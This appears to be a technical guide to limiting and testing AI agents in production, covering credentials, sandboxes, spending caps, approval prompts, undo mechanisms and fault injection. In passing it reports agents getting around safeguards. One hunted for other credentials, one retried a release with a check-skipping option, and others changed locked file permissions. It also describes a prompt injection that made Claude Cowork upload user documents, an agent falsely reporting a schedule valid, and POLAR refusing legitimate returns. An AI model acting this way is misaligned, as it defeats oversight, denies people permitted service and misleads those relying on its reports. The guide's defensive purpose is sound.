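If staging and production use separate accounts, no credential works in both, so an agent that mistakes production for staging gets an error. This is a realistic mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists an incident at the company in which an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

The shop has to pay for a second set of services and keep the test data realistic. If staging becomes too different from production, trials there are weak evidence of how the agent will behave on the live system.

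The usual mistake is to give staging and production separate names but leave them connected. If somebody creates staging by copying production, the copy may include production passwords and customers' real email addresses, and a trial run could then email those customers. Shared automation can also connect systems. *Permitted but Unauthorized* describes an agent in the Cline software project that sorted bug reports but shared credentials with the system that published new versions. An attacker used this to publish an unauthorised version of a tool with millions of users. An agent could also have affected releases by mistake through the same shared credentials.

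### No stray credentials within reach

A narrow credential doesn't limit the agent if it can find a broader one. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that running programs can read) for other credentials, much as PocketOS's agent did. Removing other credentials from any machine the agent uses prevents this, but it is less convenient for developers, who can no longer leave passwords saved there.

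The most common mistake is to run the agent under an employee's login, which gives it access to everything that person has saved. The agent should have its own login. Another mistake is to delete a password from a file and forget the copies in old versions or backups, so the shop should cancel any stray credential its inspection finds rather than just delete it.

### Isolated execution and a list of permitted addresses

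A sandbox limits the agent's commands to chosen files and network addresses. The operating system enforces the file limits, and a program outside the sandbox forwards network requests only to listed addresses. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both limits, because without network limits the agent can send out any file it can read, and without file limits it can alter the files that keep it inside. Zed, a maker of code-editing software, by default blocks writing outside the project, changes to the project's version history, and all network requests.

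A sandbox also reduces interruptions, because the agent doesn't need approval for each command inside it. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. Both companies sell coding agents, and these figures measure convenience rather than accidents avoided.

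These restrictions need upkeep. Haugland warns that a simple sandbox breaks ordinary steps such as building and testing a program, because these need unexpected permissions. Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands until the error messages showed which restriction was responsible. Isolation can also hide the agent's activity from the company using it. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor what Claude Cowork was doing inside its sealed environment.

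Two misconfigurations are easy to overlook. The first is a sandbox that covers only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, one option leaves Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers running directly on the user's machine. The second is permitting an address without accounting for everything the service there offers. Anthropic let Claude Cowork contact the company's own servers, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to somebody else's Anthropic account. An agent can also misuse a permitted service by accident. If the lamp shop permits the payment company's address so that the agent can issue refunds, the agent can also reach the function that deletes customers, and only the narrow credential will stop it from deleting them.

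### Caps on amount and rate

An agent with permission to issue refunds can issue the wrong ones without breaking any of the limits described so far. Suppose the shop caps refunds at $50 each and $500 a day, its most expensive lamp costs $400, and the agent handles 1,000 tasks a week, or about 143 a day. One morning, the agent starts to misread every order as a broken $400 lamp. In the table, the payment system reduces each refund to whatever the caps still allow, which gives the largest possible loss.

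| Caps in force | One wrong refund | 143 misread orders in a day | A loop that sends 10,000 refunds in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $57,200 | $4,000,000 |
| $50 a refund | $50 | $7,150 | $500,000 |
| $500 a day | $400 | $500 | $500 |
| Both | $50 | $500 | $500 |

The daily cap limits how much the agent can lose in a day. The $50 cap on each refund doesn't lower that maximum, and it can't set one by itself because the loss grows with the number of refunds. It helps on ordinary days, when the agent makes a single mistake, and it still limits the size of each refund if the daily count fails.

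If nobody notices the fault, the shop loses $500 a day, or $1,500 over a long weekend. Losses would take 20 days to reach the $10,000 ceiling in the earlier example of a rare, very large loss. The shop should therefore treat reaching the cap as an alarm. A limit of two refunds an hour would give people more time to respond. The agent would need about five hours to spend $500, compared with less than two hours at its normal pace and perhaps seconds if it got stuck in a loop. The Directorate similarly recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

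Caps delay some legitimate refunds. If a bad batch leads to 16 valid $50 refunds in one day, the agent can pay ten and must pass the other six to a clerk, who costs $3 per refund, or $18 in total. That is a small cost for limiting the agent's refunds to $500 a day. But a cap set close to normal spending would send cases to the clerk almost every day, and someone would soon raise it.

The daily cap is harder to build than the $50 one. As Tallam points out, most permission systems judge each request alone, without reference to earlier ones. That is enough to reject a $60 refund, but a daily cap needs a running total, and there are several ways to get it wrong:

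- If each copy of the agent has its own total, 30 copies can pay out $15,000 a day.
- If the total returns to zero at midnight, the agent can pay $500 just before and $500 just after. A total for the previous 24 hours avoids this.
- If the total counts only confirmed refunds, payments that timed out but went through don't count. The system should count each refund before sending it, and subtract it only if it definitely failed.
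- If the $50 cap applies to each request, an agent trying to be helpful may split a $200 refund into four. A cap on the total for each order prevents this.

The caps also apply only to payments. An agent that misreads 143 orders might still email 143 customers promising refunds, so the email tool needs its own cap.

### Asking a person to confirm

Some actions are too useful to forbid but too risky for an agent to take on its own. The Directorate recommends requiring a person's approval where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records or resetting a system. It also advises that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask. For the lamp shop, the list might include refunds above the cap, any deletion, any email to more than 20 customers and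 any change to permissions.

When an agent asks for permission to do everything, people stop reading the prompts, which weakens the safeguard. Anthropic found in one analysis that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

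The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so employees guarding their own company's data might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it uses to promote the alternative, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

The earlier rule for handovers assumed that the clerk would catch the mistake. If the clerk misses some mistakes, a prompt to check saves proportionally less. Suppose 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong and a clerk paid $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to check one, which costs 25 cents. Checking a $50 refund saves 50 cents on average if the clerk catches every mistake, but only about 7 cents, less than the check costs, if the clerk catches 13.6% of them. At that lower rate, checking a $5,000 refund still saves $6.80 on average,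 well above the 25-cent cost.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions. Anthropic's figures suggest that this works only if approval prompts are rare. Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 49.5% of active command-line users had created rules that approve certain commands automatically. Many of those rules approve any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which permits almost anything. A company should therefore set these rules centrally.

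Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, although many may have done so because they wanted something different, not because they had spotted a danger.

A prompt also has to show what will happen. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that it describe the actual external effect, such as the recipients and attachment of an email, rather than ask "continue?" For a large refund, the shop could show:

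```
action:             refund $380 to the card ending 0291
system:             PRODUCTION
order:              4502, one floor lamp
customer paid:      $380 on 3 October
refunded so far:    $0
can be cancelled:   no
if you decline:     the case goes to the sales team
agent's reason:     "Customer reports that the lamp arrived broken"
```

The harness should fill in the facts from the request and the shop's records. If the agent described the action itself and had confused two orders, it would describe the wrong one convincingly. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic reviewer for a similar reason, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something.

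An automatic reviewer can handle the many actions that fall between harmless and dangerous. Anthropic's reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. According to Anthropic, when the reviewer missed a case, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

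### May an agent repair its own environment?

An agent that meets a broken setting could fix it and carry on. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents tasks with planted faults and normally blocked them from changing the permission on a locked file. When the researchers lifted the block on 24 of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

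For a capable model, that is a larger gain than any prompt or monitor in the study produced, though it was on only one kind of fault. Such repairs save a clerk's time and let work continue at night. Coding agents could hardly function without them, since installing a missing component is also a repair. The contrast between the two models suggests that current models, which are stronger than both, would also benefit.

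But in that experiment, every locked file was a planted fault, and the agent was supposed to read the file. In a company, somebody may have locked it on purpose, and the error message would look the same. The agents in the read-only test also changed file permissions to finish their work, but the researchers counted that as a violation. Kaynar and colleagues ran each task in a temporary folder and graded only the answer, so a destructive repair would have done no lasting damage and would not itself have lowered the score. PocketOS's agent was also attempting a repair. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions, so greater capability alone doesn't solve the problem.

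Suppose 95% of the permission errors that the shop's agent meets are genuine faults, and the other 5% are deliberate restrictions. If repairing each fault saves a $3 handover, the repairs save an average of $2.85 per error (0.95 × $3). They are therefore worthwhile only if overriding a deliberate restriction costs less than $57 on average ($2.85 / 0.05). The cost may be that low for a temporary file, but it is unlikely to be for customer records.

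The agent should therefore be free to repair anything disposable, such as its own working folder or a sandbox nobody else uses. For shared systems, the shop can offer a few specific repairs as tools, such as `refresh_stock_cache`, and limit how often the agent uses them. The agent should submit any other change to the system's owner as a proposal, particularly a change to permissions, credentials, tests or safety checks. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that failed a check before releasing software, then retried with an option that skipped the check.

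The harness should also report every repair to the system's owner. If an agent refreshes the stock cache 40 times a week without reporting it, its own tasks keep running, but the people who could fix the fault may not find out about it, and the clerks and customers who use the same stock count keep getting wrong numbers.

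## Making actions reversible

Even with a $500 daily cap, the lamp shop's agent can send ten wrong refunds, and even with a narrow login, it can cancel the wrong order. The harm from such a mistake depends largely on whether the shop can reverse it. To make that possible, somebody has to save the old price, the deleted record or the booking number before anything goes wrong.

### Four classes of action

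*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world. It calls the first class "idempotent" but defines it as actions that change nothing, so "read-only" is clearer. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses similar classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Meaning | Lamp shop example | Suggested freedom |
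|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing outside the agent changes. | Look up a stock count. | Act. |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly. | Edit a draft product page, then put the old text back. | Act, then report it. |
| Compensable | A second action offsets the effect at a known cost. | Book a courier, then cancel for a $6 fee. | Ask first, or spend from an approved budget. |
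| Irreversible | Nothing can restore the earlier state or acceptably offset the change. | Email one customer's address to another. | Never act without a person's authorisation. |

Waghmare and Sufi add a fifth class, "hard to recover", for actions that only a person or an outside company can repair. The PocketOS deletion fits this class because Railway had to restore the data.

A better model can't make an action easier to undo. As Zhai and colleagues point out, no planner can unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment. The only way to reduce the harm from such actions is to change the tools or the order of the work, for example by adding a cancel function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

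The suggested freedoms are too narrow to adopt unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi count any message meant for an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. The shop's agent ends every task with an email to a customer, so it would need approval about 1,000 times a week. Waghmare and Sufi applied their software to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and found that it would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. People who see that many prompts stop reading them.

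The class shows how far the shop could repair a mistake, not how bad the mistake would be. Sending an email with a spelling error is irreversible but nearly harmless, while a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Waghmare and Sufi say that the classes shouldn't replace judgements about severity or authorisation. The shop could let the agent send routine emails without approval and require approval only for irreversible actions that could cost more than, say, $200.

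### The class depends on the deployment

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

Suppose the agent changes a lamp's price from $50 to $5. If the shop's system keeps old prices and the agent's login can restore them, the change is reversible until a customer sees it. Once somebody buys the lamp for $5, the shop can only compensate, by accepting a $45 loss or by cancelling the sale and apologising. If only the sales manager can restore prices, the change is hard to undo from the start. If the system discards old prices after 30 days, an unnoticed change to a rarely sold lamp may become permanent.

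The shop should therefore write down how to undo each action that changes something, who may do it, what it costs and how long the option lasts:

```
action:         book a courier for order 4417
undo:           cancel_courier, with the booking number
who may undo:   the agent's own login
cost:           $6
until:          17:00 on the day before collection
after that:     ask the sales team
last tested:    2 October, in staging
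```

Documented undo commands don't always work. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether reopening a closed browser tab restores unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box but Safari didn't, and all three lost text in a richer editor. Waghmare and Sufi also found that the documented way to undo a saved change in git restored the files but lost the record of a half-finished merge.

Published labels are only a starting point for the same reason. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 MCP tools. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are classed as irreversible in the draft labels. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft on only 75 and chose a more severe class for most of the rest. MCP's own hints let a tool's owner mark it as read-only or destructive, but there is no hint for compensable actions. Classes derived from the hints differed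 from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared.

Nobody can undo a disclosure of data. If the agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, neither restoring a backup nor deleting the message makes the recipient forget what they read. Two actions that seem safe separately can also disclose data together. For example, the agent may read a customer's record, which changes nothing, and then include her address in a web request.

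Waghmare and Sufi's software deals with this by treating outgoing requests as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the 1,209 runs, this added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that a simpler rule about reading and writing would have produced. Waghmare and Sufi measured the benefit on deliberate attacks, so it's unclear how many accidental disclosures their rule would catch.

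### Previews and delayed deletion

A preview lists what an action would change without changing it. Suppose the agent wants to delete 12 discontinued lamps from the catalogue:

1. The agent calls the deletion tool in preview mode.
2. The tool returns the matching products, their number, and whether anyone can restore them. It gives this list an identifier.
3. The harness compares the number with a limit, such as 20 products. If the tool has ignored a misspelt filter and matched all 1,240 products in the catalogue, the harness stops here.
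4. Otherwise the agent sends the identifier back, and the tool deletes only the products on the list. If any of them has changed since the preview, the tool refuses and the agent has to start again.

The identifier prevents a common mistake, where the tool runs the search again and deletes products that weren't in the preview. A preview doesn't make the deletion reversible, and it won't help if the list contains the wrong 12 lamps.

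Delayed deletion covers that case by separating the request from the erasure:

1. The tool marks the 12 products as deleted and hides them from ordinary searches.
2. It notifies the catalogue's owner and gives the date on which the products will disappear for good.
3. Until then, anyone with permission can restore them by removing the mark.
4. After that date, a scheduled program that the agent can't control erases them.

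The delay has to be longer than the time someone might take to notice the deletion. Railway's 48 hours would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed its deletion almost at once. But if an agent deletes something at 18:00 on the Friday before a three-day weekend, the first person to look may not arrive until 9:00 on Tuesday, 87 hours later. A week would be a safer minimum for the lamp shop.

The agent also shouldn't have permission to empty the bin or shorten the delay. The tool should report that the data still take up space, because an agent trying to clear a full disk may otherwise see no improvement and delete more. Delayed deletion protects only against deletion, so if the agent overwrites a product's description, the old version doesn't go into the bin.

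### Snapshots and other people's later work

A snapshot is a copy of the current state that the harness saves just before a change, so it makes overwriting reversible as well. The harness saves the old value, confirms that the copy exists, makes the change and records where the copy is. If it can't save the copy, it should withhold the change or treat it as irreversible.

A serious objection to restoring snapshots is that other people may have changed the data since the snapshot was taken. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. An agent edited the file, sometimes followed by another edit, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions.

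| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole saved file | Restores the file | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Restores the file | Leaves the decision to a person | Leaves the decision to a person |
| Compare the saved, edited and current files, then merge | Restores the file | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the decision to a person |

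The same loss can go unnoticed in a database. When the researchers removed a table that an agent had created, they also erased a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then matched its state from before the agent started, so a check that only compared the two would have passed.

The best reply to the objection is to undo only the agent's own change. For the mispriced lamp, the harness can send "set the price to $50 if it is still $5". If a manager has since changed it to $45, the manager's price remains. This worked in Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, but they made the changes one after another, so they didn't test simultaneous writes.

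Restoring a database record doesn't undo actions taken outside the database. If the agent changes a delivery address and a warehouse worker ships a parcel to it, restoring the old address corrects the record, but the parcel still goes to the wrong house. Before reversing a change, the harness should check whether anyone has used the changed data and, if so, pass the case to a person.

### Backups under separate credentials

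Snapshots usually sit on the same system as the data, so one powerful credential can delete both, and the request that removed PocketOS's data also took the nearest backups out of the customer's reach. A backup under separate credentials is out of the agent's reach even if every other limit fails:

1. Every six hours, a program with its own login reads the order database. The agent's machine doesn't hold this login.
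2. The program writes a copy to storage at another company, using a credential that can add copies but can't change or delete them.
3. The storage company deletes each copy after 60 days under a rule that only two named employees can change.
4. Once a month, somebody restores the latest copy on an empty machine, counts the orders, opens a few of them and records how long the work took.

If a shop copies its data at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00, a deletion at 17:55 loses everything added since noon, nearly six hours of data. If accidents happen at random times, the average loss is three hours. If the shop takes 80 orders spread evenly over the day, it could lose about 20 and have to rebuild them from payment records and emails. Hourly copies would reduce that to three or four. If one six-hourly copy fails and nobody notices, the possible loss doubles to 12 hours, so the shop needs an alarm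 for missing copies as well as failed ones.

An untested copy may fail when it is needed. The file may be empty, it may lack a table that somebody added in spring, or the only person with the decryption key may have left. The monthly restore reveals these problems while the original data still exist. It also shows how long the shop would be closed. If the data take two days to load, the shop loses two days of sales even when the copy is perfect.

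The 60 days allow for faults that can damage data long before anyone notices. If an agent has been writing wrong addresses for ten days and the shop keeps copies for only seven, every copy contains wrong addresses. The shop has no clean version to compare with, however often it makes copies.

### The saga: undoing a chain of actions

Restoring a backup can't undo changes in outside systems, so a task that changes several of them needs a compensation for each change, such as cancelling a hotel booking. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise this, which they called a saga. A saga is a chain of steps, each paired with a compensation. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

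Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use the example of an agent that has to book a flight, a hotel and a car. With invented prices, the saga runs like this:

1. Before starting, the harness pairs each booking with its cancellation.
2. The agent books the flight for $400. The harness saves the booking number, which the cancellation will need.
3. The agent books the hotel for $300, and the harness saves that number too.
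4. The car company replies that it has no cars.
5. The harness cancels the hotel and gets back $300.
6. It cancels the flight and gets back $360, because the airline keeps a $40 fee.

The customer has no trip and has lost $40. In the usual notation, with T for a step and C for its compensation, the sequence was T₁, T₂, a failed T₃, C₂, C₁. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a hotel gives a discount to guests with a flight booking, cancelling the flight first could raise the price of the room before the harness cancels it.

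Booking in a different order would have avoided the fee. If the agent had booked the hotel first, then the car, then the flight, it would have had only the hotel to cancel when it found no car, and that would have cost nothing. But the last seat on the flight could sell while the agent is booking the hotel and car, so the best order depends on how likely each booking is to fail and how much it costs to cancel.

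A saga is weaker than an ordinary database transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does. Other people can see the half-finished state, and another traveller may have gone elsewhere because the agent briefly held the last room. Compensations can also fail. The harness should save its log outside the agent so that the cancellations can resume after a crash, and it should hand over any cancellation that keeps failing. If a car request times out, the harness should run the same check as for a timed-out refund before it cancels the rest.

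### Who writes the compensation, and when

Several research systems automate some of this for agents. They differ mainly in who writes the compensating actions and whether anything checks them before the agent acts. None has much of a track record in real use. *Always-On Agents*, the survey mentioned earlier, calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the literature on agents with lasting memory. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, finds that the evidence for rollback and related practices in agents comes mainly from code repositories and test setups.

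*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to groups of agents. The system defines the steps and compensations when it builds the workflow, and separate checking agents can trigger the compensations. STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repairs faults in cloud systems. After each attempted repair, it measures the cloud system's health, and if it has worsened, an "undo agent" reverses the recorded actions so that STRATUS can try something else. RAC (Perera and colleagues) logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then tries another tool, and finally does a full rollback.

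*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, before an agent acts, whether the action can be reversed or offset. An expert specifies which tools reverse or offset which others, and the system scores each proposed call from 0 to 1. If the expert is 90% confident in an offsetting action that loses a tenth of the value, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A chain of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring call, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, which controls ordinary applications through their screens and lets the user roll back completed steps.

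| System | Who writes the compensation | When the system uses it | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, when it builds the workflow | After a failed step or check | Better adherence to constraints in planning tasks |
| STRATUS | An undo agent, from a record of the actions | After a repair that worsens the system's health | Success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents |
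| RAC | The developer or the tool's owner, otherwise a model | After retries and other tools fail | 97% to 100% success in customer service, against 45% to 90% for a plain agent |
| POLAR | An expert, by hand | Before the call, as a check only | Higher scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type |
| TaskVM | The system, from its record of completed steps | When the user asks for a rollback | Earlier state restored in 4 of 6 trials |

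Chang and Geng tested systems on planning problems. In one, a flight delay disrupted a family dinner, and Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner past its deadline. Such tests show whether a system keeps track of its constraints, but not whether it can cancel a real booking.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud faults, where undoing a failed repair is useful because the system can then try another. But the method works only as well as it measures the system's health. If a repair deletes old backups to free disk space, measured health may well improve, and STRATUS would presumably keep the change.

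RAC's advantage over SagaLLM is mostly efficiency. In customer service, both succeeded in at least 97% of runs, counting as successes those that passed a case to a person without leaving changes behind. On harder problems with unexpected failures, SagaLLM kept making new plans. In one run without limits, it used five million tokens and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. Perera and colleagues, most of whom work for the software company WSO2, couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to run, so they compared RAC with a version they had repaired.

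The test closest to the travel example was a group booking in which the third passenger's booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with the stronger GPT-5.4. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but a deployer can't assume that a stronger model will clean up properly.

POLAR helped weaker models with airline bookings, where it raised the average score of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1. It often lowered scores in retail, where gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, POLAR most often refused returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. Even the airline gain may come from caution alone. When Kang and colleagues removed most of the recovery rules for one model, so that POLAR refused nearly every change, the gain was 0.087, compared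 with 0.080 for the full version. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit beyond simple refusal. POLAR also never ran the recovery steps it had found.

For a shop with a handful of tools, the most useful part of POLAR is the expert's list. Before deployment, the shop can use it to find actions that have no compensation, then add a cancel function, a cap or an approval step. This keeps a program from refusing customers' returns.

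### Compensations that a model writes

A model that makes mistakes when it books a trip can also make them when it cancels one. If asked to remove a lamp it added to an order, it might cancel the whole order. The error may go unnoticed because compensations run rarely, and usually while something else is going wrong.

Perera and colleagues share this concern about SagaLLM, which relies on a model to find both the compensation and its inputs. In RAC, a developer can specify both once for each tool, and ordinary code then runs the compensation. When nobody has specified a compensation, RAC uses a model to choose one, and this worked in their tests. Across seven planning problems with three runs each, compensations chosen by a model succeeded as often as those chosen by hand, although the study elsewhere gives a lower figure for one of the problems.

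A missing compensation may be more dangerous than a wrong one. If RAC finds none for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing. If the agent has emailed a customer to confirm her trip, RAC could cancel the flight and hotel and report a complete rollback while she still believes the trip is booked. Perera and colleagues argue that raising an error for every tool without a compensation would interrupt harmless actions such as printing a line of text. That is reasonable for a general product, but a shop can avoid the problem by labelling each tool. The harness can then skip read-only tools during a rollback, list any irreversible action for a clerk, and refuse to run a tool that has no label.

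RAC also rolls back everything after a failure, even steps that would still be useful. Perera and colleagues reply that partial recovery is unlikely to succeed once retries and other tools have failed. Zhai and colleagues studied a related problem, where the user changes the instructions during a task. Their method goes back only as far as the first action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 simulated runs, it worked about as well as starting over and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

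The lamp shop's agent probably uses fewer than ten tools that change anything. That is few enough for somebody to write each compensation by hand and test it in staging, so there is little reason to have a model generate compensations when something fails.

### Does undo encourage carelessness?

People who believe they can undo anything may check less and permit more. A study of TaskVM gives some support to this worry. Yang, Pu and colleagues had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface, and replayed the agent's work from recordings so that the results were the same in both. Participants still trusted the agent more with TaskVM.

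Before a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it can restore and which it can't, and locks any that are irreversible. This is better than an undo button that implies every step can be reversed. But TaskVM restored the earlier state in only four of six automated trials, so users can't rely on it completely. The agents it was compared with restored nothing, but they had no undo command.

For small, frequent mistakes, undo is almost certainly worth having even if people become somewhat less careful. In the earlier example, the shop's agent mishandled ten faults a week, losing $50 each time. If undo recovers $40 of each $50, the weekly loss falls from $500 to $100, and mistakes would have to become five times as common to cancel the benefit.

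This argument fails for rare, large losses if a company relies on undo instead of limits. Suppose the company lets the agent delete production data because backups exist. If one restoration in ten fails and the new permission makes a deletion ten times as likely, the expected loss is the same as it was before, without backups. The company should therefore keep its permissions and caps as tight as they were before it had undo.

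Every undo should count as a mistake by the agent, even when the repair costs nothing. If a clerk reverses five of the agent's price changes a week, customers may never notice, but sooner or later the agent will make a bad change on a Friday evening, after the clerk has left, and a customer will buy a lamp mispriced at $5.

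## Testing with injected faults and deciding on release

A shop can set up its idempotency keys, caps and compensations wrongly and not find out until a tool breaks. It should therefore break the tools on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, in staging, where a wrong refund costs nothing. This lets the shop measure a recovery rate for its own agent and tools, which it can't get from published experiments, and helps it decide how much the agent may do alone.

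### The test procedure

1. Choose faults from the environment's own history. The lamp shop can find them in its inspection table, logs and support tickets, and should start with the frequent and expensive ones. The owner of a new system can start from public bug reports, as Iannillo and colleagues did for MCP-Injector.
2. Place an injector between the agent and its tools. The injector forwards each call to the real tool in staging and can delay, alter or replace the reply. The agent and the tools need no changes.
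3. Decide in advance which call triggers each fault and whether the fault persists. If the injector makes random choices, it should start from a saved number, called a seed, so that the shop can repeat them.
4. Run every task several times without faults. Some of these runs should leave the injector out, to show whether it disturbs the agent even when idle.
5. Run the same tasks with faults, and log every fault that fires.
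6. Score the final state, the truth of the agent's report and any forbidden action separately.

Tests should include repeated fault-free runs because agents' results vary even without faults. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs left the same final state only 63.3% of the time, so comparing one run with a fault to one without can't show what the fault did. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that many agents did worse when the same request was reworded, even if they coped well with faults. The shop should therefore also vary the customer's wording, using the same variations with and without faults.

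The log matters because a planned fault may never occur. In 12.2% of the runs that Iannillo and colleagues meant to disturb, no fault fired, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Leaving those runs out increased the average fall in score from 60% to 67%. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provided almost no evidence about brief faults. MCP-Injector also can't truncate a result. Truncated data caused the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' study, so a deployer should add that fault.

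Here are four tests the lamp shop might write:

| Fault | Source | When it fires | How long it lasts | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count is 26 hours old | Shelf checks | First stock call | Whole run | No promise of a replacement |
| Refund goes through but the reply gets lost | Payment log | First refund call | One call | One $50 refund, correctly reported |
| Same, and the status lookup also fails | Payment log | First refund call | Whole run | A handover that marks the refund as unknown |
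| Order lookup returns an error | Two past outages | First lookup | Whole run | A handover that names the missing information |

The number of runs limits how precisely the shop can measure recovery. If the agent recovers in 40 of 50 runs with faults, its recovery rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. With 160 recoveries in 200 runs, the margin is about 5.5 points. The shop should calculate a separate rate for each kind of fault.

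### Three scores for each run

An agent can complete a task correctly and still act unsafely. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, about 10% of the runs that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion (2,589 of 26,151). Runs on tasks with no safety criteria automatically passed on safety, so the share would be higher if they were excluded.

Suppose the lamp shop's refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost. Five runs might end like this:

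| What the agent did | Final state | Report | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the status, then told the customer that she had her $50 | Correct | True | None |
| Used an administrator's login to check the status, then told her the same | Correct | True | Yes |
| Handed over with the refund marked as unknown | Unfinished | True | None |
| Handed over and wrote that no money had left the account | Unfinished | False | None |
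| Sent a second refund under a new key and reported one | $50 too much | False | Yes |

A single pass mark would not distinguish between the first two runs and might not distinguish among the last three. The third run costs the shop $3 of a clerk's time, while the fourth may lead the clerk to pay again.

The program that scores the final state should compare the whole database before and after the run and check the log of outgoing messages. If it checks only order 4417, it will miss a change to order 4471. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for unrequested actions of this kind. In one of its tasks, a user asks to move a meeting that includes outside partners, and the agent fails if it also sends them new invitations.

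The shop should count attempts at forbidden actions even when permissions block them, because the same attempt could succeed where that restriction is missing. A task score can miss improper actions. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on a set of airline-service tasks, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to give improper refunds, credits or upgrades about four times as often.

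Code can check most of the amounts and statuses in a report, but a person or a language model has to judge the rest. If a model does the judging, somebody should first label a sample by hand and compare the model's labels with their own. *AgentCheck* compared its judging model with two people and measured agreement of 0.69 to 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It still relies on coded checks for the main verdict.

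### Repeating a run with one fault

AgentCheck, the workbench mentioned earlier, helps a developer reproduce a failure and test a remedy:

1. The agent does a task with working tools, and the workbench records every response.
2. The agent repeats the task. The workbench replays the recorded responses but changes one, for example by replacing it with a timeout. If the agent then makes a call that has no recorded response, the call goes to the real tool.
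3. The developer adds a remedy, such as an automatic retry, and repeats the run with the same fault.
4. If every check that failed in the second run now passes, the workbench reports the fix as confirmed.

In one scenario, the injected timeout affected a tool that checks schedules for automated jobs. Llama 3.3 70B never received the tool's answer but reported that the schedule was valid. With the retry, it received the real answer and reported correctly. The first run makes real calls, so the tools have to be read-only or run in a staging environment.

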